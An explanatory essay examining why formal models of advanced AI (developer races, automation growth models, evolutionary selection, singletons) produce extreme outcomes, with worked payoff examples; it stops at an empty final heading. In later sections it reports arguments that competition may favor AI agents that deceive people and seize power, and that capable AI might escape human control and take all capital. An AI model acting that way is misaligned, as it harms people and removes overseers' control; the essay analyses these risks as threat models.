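# Why formal models of the AI future favor corner solutions

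## What corner solutions are and where models of advanced AI produce them

A corner solution is an outcome at the edge of what is possible. A shopper choosing between two goods reaches a corner solution by spending the whole budget on one of them. Buying some of each is an interior solution. Economists developed the terms for consumers and firms, but corner solutions also appear in formal models of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that could do most or all of the work people now do. In many of these models, every developer races at full speed and neglects safety, machines do all the work, one actor controls everything, or only the most competitive strategies survive.

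The pattern has some practical importance because people have mostly used models to study whether a race between AI firms can settle anywhere short of full speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Other heads of American AI firms soon backed the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), but each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

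### Models and equilibria

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world. *The Seven Properties of Good Models* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2008) gives the example of a subway map, which leaves out the hills but suits a passenger crossing Boston better than a perfect replica of the ground would. A formal model expresses its simplifications in mathematics. Most of the models discussed here have four parts: the actors (companies, say, or countries), the choices open to each, each actor's payoff, and a rule that turns everyone's choices into an outcome, such as who finishes first and whether there is an accident.

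When one actor's payoff depends on what the others do, the model is a game, and the usual way to solve it is to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting a stag, which takes two people to catch, or hunt a hare instead. A shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets 0. The game has two equilibria, because neither hunter gains by switching alone when both hunt the stag or when both hunt hares. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the hunters reach, since that depends on what each expects the other to do.

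A model is tractable if its author can solve it and state the result, by hand or with modest computation. Gabaix and Laibson put pencil-and-paper models at one end of the scale and, at the other, problems with dozens of continuously changing quantities that would take a computer years or centuries to solve. Tractability usually comes from particular assumptions. *The Price of Virtue*, Cherrier's history of tractability in economics, lists common ones, including full information, a single representative actor, symmetry, and linearity (payoffs that plot as straight lines).

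### A laboratory that divides its effort

Suppose an AI laboratory puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest, 1 − x, into safety. Speed earns 3 per unit and safety earns 2:

payoff = 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x

The payoff keeps rising as x increases, so the laboratory chooses x = 1. Each additional bit of speed is worth the same amount, so if it makes sense to move some effort out of safety, it makes sense to move all of it. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Consumer Choice* uses the same kind of formula for perfect substitutes. A shopper who likes Coke and Pepsi equally buys no Pepsi when Coke costs $1 and Pepsi costs $1.50.

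Now give a second laboratory the same payoff minus x squared. The new term might stand for the mistakes that pile up when people hurry:

payoff = 2 + x − x²

Here each increase in speed adds less to the laboratory's payoff than the one before. The marginal gain is 1 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 0.5, so the laboratory stops there. Its payoff at that point is 2.25, compared with 2 at either end of the scale.

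The two laboratories also respond differently when the reward for speed changes.

| Reward for speed | Share for speed, first laboratory | Share for speed, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The first laboratory puts everything into speed when the reward is above 2 and everything into safety when it is below 2. At exactly 2 it is indifferent, like the shopper when Coke and Pepsi cost the same. The second laboratory also puts everything into speed when the reward is 4 or more. Below 4, it reduces the amount it puts into speed by 0.05 for every 0.1 drop in the reward, until that amount reaches zero. The second laboratory can therefore still end at a corner, because a curved payoff allows an interior solution but does not guarantee one.

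The difference matters a lot for policy. If a government taxed speed and brought the reward down from 3 to 2.2, the first laboratory would not change its behavior, and the government might well conclude that taxes do not work on it. A further cut of 0.3 would make the laboratory reverse its behavior completely. A small trial would not have given any warning, because behavior at a corner is the same whether the threshold is near or far. A small trial would be much more informative at the second laboratory, where the response to a small tax is a fair guide to the response to a somewhat larger one.

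### The same jump with two rivals

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for two developers who each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59. If only one is safe, it earns 5.4 and its unsafe rival earns 121.6 unless disaster strikes. If both are unsafe, each earns 68 unless disaster strikes. A disaster wipes out an unsafe developer's earnings with probability p.

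When p is below about 0.515, mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium, because a developer does better by being unsafe even if its rival is safe. When p is above about 0.921, mutual safety is the only equilibrium. In between, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. The payoffs also imply that both developers do better under mutual safety than mutual unsafety once p exceeds about 0.13. Between about 0.13 and 0.515, they end at the unsafe corner although both would prefer the safe one.

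There is also a mixed state between the corners, but it is unstable. The paper models a population of players under replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the average spread and the others shrink. At p = 0.7, for example, safe and unsafe play earn the same when about 40% of the population is safe. If the safe share is slightly higher, it grows until everyone is safe, and if it is slightly lower, it shrinks to zero. So a policy that raised p from 0.3 to 0.7 would make mutual safety possible, but it would not shift a population that had already settled on unsafe play. That would also require changing what players expect of one another, or getting enough of them to switch to safe play at once.

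### Three families of models

Models of races between developers come closest to these examples. Each developer weighs speed against safety while a rival does the same, and the extreme is racing, which means going as fast as possible with as little safety as the model allows. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal AI race model, teams take no precautions when capability hardly affects who wins. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two economies that each value their own AI capability minus a multiple of the rival's. Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, only slows capability growth in this payoff, so both sides cut it to the lowest viable level. However, models differ in what they count as racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a safety scale from 0 to 1 but compares only two points on it, a moratorium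 at 1 and a race at 0.85. Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed from zero to one at every moment, and find some equilibria in which both firms race forever and others in which both match the speed of safety progress.

In models of economic growth with automation, the extreme is full automation, where output no longer needs human labor. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that computers can in principle do every kind of work and that computing power grows without limit. In the long run, computers do all the work that growth depends on, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero. Wages stay positive, and people may keep some less essential jobs, so the corner is in the division of income. A model can also have a corner at one level but not at another. In the task-based model of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), each task goes entirely to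 machines or entirely to people, whichever is cheaper, but the economy as a whole uses both as long as people remain cheaper for some tasks.

Models of evolutionary selection require variation, inheritance and different rates of spread, but they don't require anyone to calculate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and applies them to competing AI systems. The extreme case is total competition, which removes every behavior that does not help an actor survive or win. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competitive selection could leave the most influential AI agents with selfish tendencies. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom goes further, describing scenarios in which unguided evolution gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about, though he does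 not predict this. The outcome depends heavily on who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the argument about selfish AI, compares developers to breeders, who can favor docile animals over aggressive ones even in a ruthless market.

Control by a single actor belongs to more than one of these families. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A race could produce a singleton if the winner used its technological lead to stop others from catching up. In Bostrom's account of evolution, this corner solution is the remedy for another, because only a singleton could take control of an evolutionary process that was heading for disaster.

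### The question and three answers

In *Discussion*, a comment published with Restrepo's chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AI in economic terms and note that a parsimonious description of production yields "striking predictions". An extreme prediction could reflect the world or the model's simplifications. One way to check is to replace an assumption the author made for tractability with a more realistic one, keep everything else the same, and see whether the outcome stays at the corner. Subtracting x squared from the laboratory's payoff was a replacement of this kind. It removed the corner when the reward for speed was 3 but not when it was 4.5, so the answer can depend on magnitudes as well as on the shape of the formula.

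There are three views on why these models produce extreme outcomes. The first is that the extremes come from the mathematics, because modelers choose linear payoffs, identical actors and either-or options to make their models solvable, and these assumptions push outcomes to an edge. The second is that the extremes describe the world, because advanced AI would weaken the limits, such as the scarcity of skilled labor, that keep most economies and rivalries somewhere in the middle. The third is that the models deliberately exaggerate one force to make its effect easy to see, and that it is a mistake to read them as forecasts.

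## The case that the extremes come from the mathematics

If the extremes come from the mathematics, they come mostly from three common simplifications: payoffs that are linear in the choice, menus with only two options, and long-run limits, which describe where a process ends up after unlimited time.

### Payoffs that are linear in the choice

The laboratory with a straight-line payoff never divided its effort, and firms in a much richer model can behave the same way. In the race that Fudenberg and Koh model, development at any speed *a* between 0 and 1 has no direct cost. When the leading firm compares speeds, the only part of its payoff that depends on *a* has the form

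a × M

where M is the value of slightly more capability. It counts the extra profit and the longer lead over the rival, minus the extra risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If M is positive, the best speed is 1, and if M is negative, the best speed is 0.

In the two main equilibria, the firms use only three speeds: full speed, a complete pause, and the speed at which safety research advances. They match the speed of safety research only when AI capability is exactly at the level that research can handle. Below that level there is no risk, so a firm speeds up. Risk begins just above it, so a firm there has a reason to stop. A firm therefore stays at that level as safety research raises it.

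A cost that rose with the square of speed would change this. If the cost of developing at speed *a* were a², the firm would maximize aM − a², and its best speed would be M/2 for any M between 0 and 2. It would develop at half speed when M was 1 and at quarter speed when M was 0.5. Such a cost is plausible, since a firm in a hurry has to outbid others for chips and engineers. Fudenberg and Koh say they chose their profit formula "to simplify the analysis", and note that some well-known models of experimentation are linear in the same way.

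Linearity makes the firms' behavior abrupt but not necessarily reckless, since they can still settle at the pace of safety research. A leader that starts above the safety level may also race for a while and then pause, so its average speed over the whole period falls between the extremes.

### Menus of two options

Some models leave out intermediate strategies. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers race through a number of rounds toward a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers pay nothing and move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. The model has a rule for partial safety, under which a developer who is unsafe half the time runs half the risk, but it allows only three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Han and colleagues say they stopped at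 three "for the sake of simplicity".

In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) model only "the binary extremes of developer behaviour". They say this keeps an already expansive problem manageable, and they leave mixed, random and conditional strategies to later work.

A menu this short can hide the best outcome. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and a developer who is always unsafe has a 40% chance of disaster. Suppose also that the final prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. If two developers both spend a share q of their time on unsafe work, their average speed is 1 + 0.5q and their chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − 0.4q. Compared with full safety, each can expect to earn, per round,

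(1 + 0.5q)(1 − 0.4q)

This comes to 1 if both developers are always safe and 0.9 if both are always unsafe, so full safety looks best when those are the only options. At q = 0.25, however, it comes to about 1.01, so the developers would do slightly better by cutting corners a quarter of the time.

Complete safety by both developers is the best outcome for the pair, but it is not an equilibrium. In this model the faster developer takes the whole prize, and developers who finish together split it. If both are completely safe, either one can go very slightly faster and take the whole prize while adding almost no risk. The rival then has the same reason to go a little faster still, and this continues until both are unsafe all the time. If developers can choose only between complete safety and none, mutual safety is also an equilibrium once the chance of disaster exceeds two-thirds, because the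 only way to go faster brings the full risk. Adding intermediate options would therefore remove the safe corner and leave the unsafe one. The winner-takes-all prize causes the extreme, however many options there are.

Some modelers defend a short list of options as realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* justifies its two options on the ground that governments actually decide that way, but it also lists this restriction as a limitation, along with the assumptions that there are only two players and that they play once. The paper predicts that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be rational in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone", and that adding players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. Making the model more realistic could therefore move the outcome toward the middle or toward the racing corner, depending on which assumption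 is relaxed first.

### Long-run limits

Suppose machines and people produce equal amounts today, and machine output grows by 3% a year while human output grows by 2%. Machines will account for 52% of the total after 10 years, 73% after 100 years and 99% after 500 years. In the limit, their share is 100%. If machine output grew by 12% a year instead, the share would reach 99% after 50 years, but the limit would be the same.

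Any lasting difference in growth rates leads to a share of 0 or 1. Modelers like limits because a complicated path often has a simple endpoint, such as Restrepo's result that labor's share of income falls toward zero. A government can learn very little from the endpoint alone about whether it has five years or five centuries to prepare. The endpoint also depends on the difference in growth rates lasting forever, which is a strong assumption about any economy.

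Han and colleagues assume that new strategies appear so rarely that the population of developers is almost always uniform. They say they do this "for convenience of numerical computations". Under this assumption, an 80% frequency of unsafe behavior means that all developers are unsafe 80% of the time, not that 80% of them are unsafe at any one moment. The calculation excludes lasting mixtures of safe and unsafe developers, so every state it reports is a corner.

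Han and colleagues add that the assumption does not affect their analytical results. Their formula for when safe behavior prevails in a short race contains only the speed advantage and the probability of disaster. Cimpeanu and colleagues later found much the same pattern in computer simulations where every developer interacts with every other. The assumption may therefore be harmless when asking which behavior is more common, but it cannot help determine whether the two could coexist.

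### Growth against extinction in "The A.I. Dilemma"

The clearest evidence that a technical assumption can determine a model's recommendation comes from a model with no competing actors. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI system that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction.

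Jones measures the value of a year of life in multiples of a person's annual consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since a typical estimate puts a year of life at $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. Society should keep running the AI until

value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. Economists describe this curvature with a number, γ (gamma). With a higher γ, the benefit of extra consumption fades faster and people are more averse to risk.

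| Utility function | Years of AI use | Consumption compared with today | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise that value from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, a 57% increase is enough. The assumptions about the AI are the same in every row of the table. Yet a government that used the first row would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while one that used the second would stop after four and a half years.

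Linear utility produces a corner solution. If well-being equals consumption, its expected value grows at the growth rate minus the extinction risk, or 9% a year in this example. Society should therefore never stop, even though its chance of surviving falls toward zero. A curved utility function removes this corner, much as subtracting x squared did for the second laboratory.

There is also a corner at the other end. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the right-hand side of the equation is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all for any of the three values of γ. Under logarithmic utility, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% changes the advice from 40 years to none. The decline is steep but continuous, since the same formula gives about 23 years at a risk of 1.2% and about 7 years at 1.5%. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up" and says he aims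 to show how the answer depends on the setup.

Jones also considers a yes-or-no version, in which society decides whether to accept a single, immediate risk of extinction in return for a singularity that makes consumption infinite. If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing. If γ is 2, it should accept at most about 7%, because well-being then has an upper limit even when consumption is infinite.

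At the opposite extreme, when γ is above 1, the acceptable risk falls to zero as society's discount rate approaches zero, because an endless future is at stake. But if the AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 is about 30% under Jones's standard discount rate and 91% under a much lower one. Longer lives and a lower risk of extinction both add years of life, so extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

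### What critics of economic modeling have argued

Economists met this problem long before anyone modeled AI. In the growth models that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar developed in the 1930s and 1940s, a small departure from balanced growth led to ever-rising unemployment or lasting inflation. Robert Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* traced this result to the assumption that firms must use labor and capital in fixed proportions. When he let firms substitute one for the other, the model economy returned to steady growth.

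Solow accepted that all theories rest on assumptions that are not quite true. He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions depend sensitively on it, and he argued that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. By his definition, crucial assumptions include the curvature of utility in Jones's model and the winner-takes-all prize in the race model of Han and colleagues.

Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, examines why people make false assumptions. Sometimes they believe that the factor they leave out has a negligible effect. In other cases they make what Hindriks calls a tractability assumption, without which the problem would be impossible or much harder to solve. The difference matters because dropping a tractability assumption may change the result a lot, whereas putting back a negligible factor would not.

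His main example is a measure of productivity growth that Solow proposed in 1957. Solow assumed perfect competition, in which prices equal the cost of producing one more unit, because nobody could observe that cost directly. Measured this way, productivity seemed to rise in booms and fall in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped the assumption and argued that the pattern came at least partly from firms charging more than this cost. Werner Roeger later compared two versions of the measure that should agree in theory but did not, and found that these higher prices explained more than 90% of the difference. The assumption economists had made to get an answer had created a false pattern in the data, and they learned this only by finding a way to do without it.

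Cherrier uses the term "tractability traps" for temporary simplifications that become conventions. One of her examples is a corner solution, a well-known model in which the best tax on capital is zero. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez thought the model had lasted because economists had no tractable alternative. Cherrier also cites Chiara Lisciandra, who studied a model of trade and concluded that one of its simplifying assumptions could not be changed without changing the whole structure. In some models, it may therefore be impossible to replace one assumption and keep everything else the same.

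The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects more generally that economic models seldom isolate the effect of a single cause, as a good experiment does. Galileo, for example, rolled balls down smooth slopes to remove disturbances. Economics has few general principles, so modelers have to add many details about the actors and their options to derive a result. The result may then depend on those details, which makes the model over-constrained.

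Fuller (2025) builds on this work by separating realistic assumptions from two unrealistic kinds, Galilean and tractability assumptions. Leaving election cycles out of a model of a race between states would be a Galilean assumption, since it removes a distraction from the rivalry. Limiting developers to two strategies is a tractability assumption, and it could affect the behavior the modeler wants to explain.

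Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, is more concerned with how people use models. He calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have only a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions to policy without enough scrutiny. In his view, the need for tractability does not excuse this. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models rigorously against data rather than reject them in advance for assumptions that look unrealistic.

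That advice is reasonable for a model of banks or business cycles, but it is much harder to follow for AI races, where Han and colleagues turned to theory because there was so little data. They still describe their model as "directly useful for policy makers". Until better data exist, the main check available is to change the assumptions one at a time, and a policymaker should want to see that done before relying on the conclusions.

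### Tractable models with interior results

The best objection to this whole line of argument is that tractable models often have interior solutions. The standard example is the Cobb-Douglas production function, one of the most common formulas in economics:

output = A × machines^0.3 × workers^0.7

Here A stands for the level of technology. If each worker earns what one additional worker would add to output, workers as a group receive exactly 70% of income, regardless of A or the number of machines. According to Cherrier, a major argument for using this function was that models containing it were easy to solve and its exponents were easy to estimate from data. Economists who chose it for tractability were therefore also assuming a labor share that can never reach a corner.

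Two other formulas are just as easy to solve. In one, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so output is the number of machines plus the number of workers. In the other, they work only in fixed proportions, with 30 machines for every 70 workers. The table shows labor's share of income in an economy with 70 workers.

| Machines | Perfect substitutes | Cobb-Douglas | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
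| 30 | 70% | 70% | Undetermined |
| 300 | 19% | 70% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.2% | 70% | 100% |

When machines become plentiful, workers lose almost everything under the first formula, keep their share under the second and receive all the income under the third. The formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 for fixed proportions. A student could solve any of the three by hand, so ease of solution cannot explain why a modeler gets one result rather than another.

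There are many similar cases. Cherrier describes how economists adopted quadratic payoffs because they were easy to compute with. These payoffs contain a squared term, like the second laboratory's, and lead to gradual responses. In the Dixit-Stiglitz model of competition, which economists also value for its tractability, many firms share a market and none takes it over. Jones's formulas are also short enough to solve by hand, and at a risk of 1% they give interior solutions for every value of γ in his table.

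The case against the mathematics therefore has to be narrower. Modelers choose among several solvable formulas, and their choice often settles the answer before they calculate anything. They tend to choose a formula that suits their question. An economist asking what happens when machines can do any job will naturally write a formula in which machines replace workers, while one studying how a central bank should adjust interest rates will choose a formula that allows small adjustments. An interior result can be just as artificial as an extreme one. If an economist used the Cobb-Douglas function above to ask whether AI will reduce labor's share of income, the answer would be no, however capable the machines became.

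## The case that the extremes describe the world

Convenient assumptions can also hide extremes that exist in the world. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* with increasing returns, the gains from doing something on a larger scale, but soon moved on to competitive markets. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in his 1994 foreword to a book by Brian Arthur, notes that the theory of such markets "cannot be made rigorous except by assuming constant returns". Smith's successors quietly dropped increasing returns. Assuming constant returns made the theory workable, but it also kept outcomes away from the extremes.

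Those who take extreme results literally think advanced AI would strengthen forces that get little weight in standard economics. The main ones are increasing returns, AI labor that an owner can copy for the price of computing power, and selection among rivals.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models two competing technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but they also value a technology more when more people have already adopted it. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

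Suppose a lead of six adopters is just enough to outweigh a buyer's natural preference. Until one technology has that lead, buyers follow their own taste, and each purchase moves the lead up or down by one, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. The lead eventually reaches six, after 36 buyers on average. From then on, even buyers who naturally prefer the other technology choose the leader, so every purchase widens the gap. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model, treats this as a case of "gambler's ruin", a standard problem in probability. By that reasoning, each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, and one that gets three adopters ahead has a 75% chance.

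An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could therefore be sure that one technology would take over but could not predict which. The winner may not be the better technology, and a small subsidy cannot reverse the result. Once A is 100 adopters ahead, a buyer who prefers B will choose B only with a subsidy worth as much to them as about 94 extra adopters.

The outcome is quite different under other kinds of returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of the paper, Arthur shows that the two technologies split the market evenly if adoption doesn't change their value. They also split it if adoption makes each one less attractive, because buyers then turn to whichever has fallen behind. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because expansion costs more once the best dam sites are taken. Arthur's example of lock-in is the car engine,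 where gasoline seems to have gained a decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better.

An AI developer would have increasing returns if its systems helped build their own successors, or if data from more users improved its product. But nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, and anyone can adopt them. So a market could lock in to one kind of AI while dozens of firms kept selling it. A modeler who wants to get from lock-in to control by one company has to add something that keeps other companies from using the winning technology.

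### Labor that its owner can copy

Human labor is scarce partly because people take a long time to raise and train. An AI worker would be a program, and its owner could run a second copy as soon as a computer was free. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask who would own what in an economy where machines could do all the work.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the American economy. But once robots can use the hammers, additional capital stays useful, and its owners'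 share of income rises toward 100%.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, which are likely to gain much more from automation than ordinary houses. They suggest that income inequality could reach something like 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

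Inequality could keep rising from there. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot invest in, and the share of American corporate capital in private firms has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to employ underused workers with imported equipment. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. In the end, nearly everything would belong to people who started rich, saved most of their income and took the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest over the long run. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could prevent this.

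The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share could rise a long way, but in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) he calls a labor share of zero a "knife-edge". For capital to grow without limit, the return on one more machine must always exceed what savers demand for waiting plus what the machine loses in value each year. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. If savers want another 3%, the return has to stay above 33% however many machines there are. If it falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

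Put another way, machines would have to produce goods worth their own cost about every three years without human help. Robot factories that could duplicate themselves in a year would easily meet this condition until they ran short of land or energy. Albrecht makes an exception for perfect substitutes, where he thinks labor becomes worthless however much capital there is. But when output is the sum of machines and workers, labor's share also falls only as machines multiply, so his condition matters there too.

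Trammell later considered whether people might keep a large share of income by selling things that others want from a human being, such as live concerts. His follow-up, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), measures a consumer's well-being as

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much well-being, but people eventually have enough of them. If L stays at 1, labor receives about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The economy ends at the opposite corner, with people spending almost all their income on one another's work.

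Trammell doubts this will happen, because people may never have enough of some things that machines provide. A country wants more weapons than its rival, however many both have, and a philanthropist might pay for happy artificial minds without limit. An evening at a concert also leaves less time for entertainment that machines may make far better. His argument shifts the dispute from what machines can do to what people will still want when they are very rich.

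Other critics question whether the owners would be human. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to assume that such capable AI would remain under human control and obey the property laws of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, makes a similar objection and adds that AI systems would end up with all the capital if they could own property. This outcome would still be extreme, but Piketty's tax would do little about it unless people also kept control of the government collecting it.

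### Selection among rivals

The outcome that Trammell and Patel describe can arise without anyone aiming at it. Patient investors' wealth outgrows that of other investors, much as a fast-breeding organism comes to outnumber slower-breeding ones. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to minds in *The Future of Human Evolution*.

He points out that people today have far fewer children than they could support. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which has depended on people wanting a limited number of children and reproducing slowly. Uploads, human minds running on computers, could copy themselves almost instantly. If nobody restricted copying, their population would grow faster than any economy until the average upload earned barely enough to keep running, and anything that did not help pay for the next copy would then be a handicap.

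Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. In the first, uploads save money by buying arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialized modules. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and rivals gradually replace them. The result could be a wealthy, sophisticated society with nobody conscious in it. In the second, minds remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, because humor, love and play no longer give them an economic advantage.

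Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Auditors might check a mind's abilities with less effort, just as a lender today checks a borrower's bank statements rather than their watch. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as ceremonies at which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

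In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) finds a similar pressure in a model of space colonization. He assumes that colonists vary in their values, act independently and cannot enforce claims to empty star systems, so whoever reaches a system first keeps it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" toward other stars. Most seeds die on the way.

Suppose that two seeds from each colony at the frontier survived on average. Some colonies could then launch sooner or send their seeds farther, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead without dying out. This continues until each frontier colony leaves one surviving successor on average. The frontier therefore advances at the greatest speed that satisfies

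seeds launched ÷ launches needed per survivor ≥ 1

If a frontier colony launches a million seeds, it can expect to lose 999,999 of them. Colonists who want to build something lasting fall behind, whatever their reasons. But the colonists leave behind resources that yield a return too slowly to be worth stopping for. Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

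In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks expects that in the much nearer future, competition among companies and armed forces will favor AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. An organization that kept slower human decision-makers would lose ground to one that replaced them. Hendrycks also argues that a species that is selfish toward other species usually has an advantage over an altruistic one. Animals often help relatives or partners who can return the favor, but AI systems would not be our relatives and might have little to gain from our help.

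### Total competition or a singleton

Bostrom thinks a society could protect valuable kinds of life by changing economic incentives. For example, it could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that enjoy their lives. But a country that did this alone would produce less than rivals that cared only about output, and selection among countries would favor those rivals. A singleton, meaning a single authority over the whole world, could spend resources on things other than growth without being outcompeted, because it would have no outside rivals.

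In this argument, total competition and a singleton are the two alternatives. If several independent powers remain, each is under pressure to give up whatever does not help it compete, whereas a single power can decide what to keep. Bostrom even considers a war in which the winners form a permanent alliance that protects some of the minds we would value, but that alliance would itself be a singleton, created by more destructive means.

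The choice is less stark than it sounds, because Bostrom defines a singleton broadly. It could be a stable alliance of leading powers or a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. A treaty that reliably held every major power to a few basic rules might also qualify. The powers could still compete a great deal within those rules, and a tax on outsourcing would still allow some outsourcing. The number of final authorities would be at a corner, but much else could stay in the middle. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

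Hendrycks looks for remedies short of a singleton, such as giving AI agents better motives, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that these remedies would last only if they put their users at little competitive disadvantage, or if no important rival could opt out.

### What the extremes depend on

A lead produces an extreme outcome only if it keeps bringing benefits as it grows. In the example of Arthur's model, suppose that additional adopters stop adding value after the fourth. The benefit of being ahead can then never outweigh a natural preference worth six adopters, so both technologies survive. If adopters stop adding value after the twentieth, one technology takes over only if it gets six ahead before the other has 15 adopters. Otherwise, both survive. Albrecht's dispute with Trammell and Patel is also about saturation,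 in this case whether the return on capital ever falls too low to justify another machine.

Rivals must also be unable to catch up. If half of every improvement in one of Arthur's technologies also reached the other, lock-in would require a lead of 12, which would take 144 buyers on average instead of 36. If every improvement reached both, lock-in would never happen. For AI, it therefore matters how quickly competitors can copy a leader's methods and buy similar chips. Contest formulas and differences in growth rates build in assumptions about that speed.

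How long selection takes depends on the length of a generation. Suppose minds that spend some effort on play leave 1% fewer copies per generation than minds that do not. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the playful ones will make up 1% of the population after about 460 generations. That is more than 11,000 years for humans, but about 15 months for minds that copy themselves once a day. The number of playful minds could grow even as their share shrank. Bostrom would count this as a disaster too, because the other minds would have taken resources that could have supported better lives.

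Finally, selection and compounding wealth both need differences that last. If every copy of an AI had the same values, there would be nothing to select among, and if values changed at random from one copy to the next, no trend could build up. Bostrom expects advanced societies to be able to prevent simple copying errors, but doubts they could foresee every effect of learning or of combining modules in new ways. Hanson wrote to a mailing list in April 1998 that it was unclear how much mutation there would be among his colonists. One extravagant heir can likewise end a dynasty's fortune, so Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending the money.

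## The case for extreme models as deliberate simplifications

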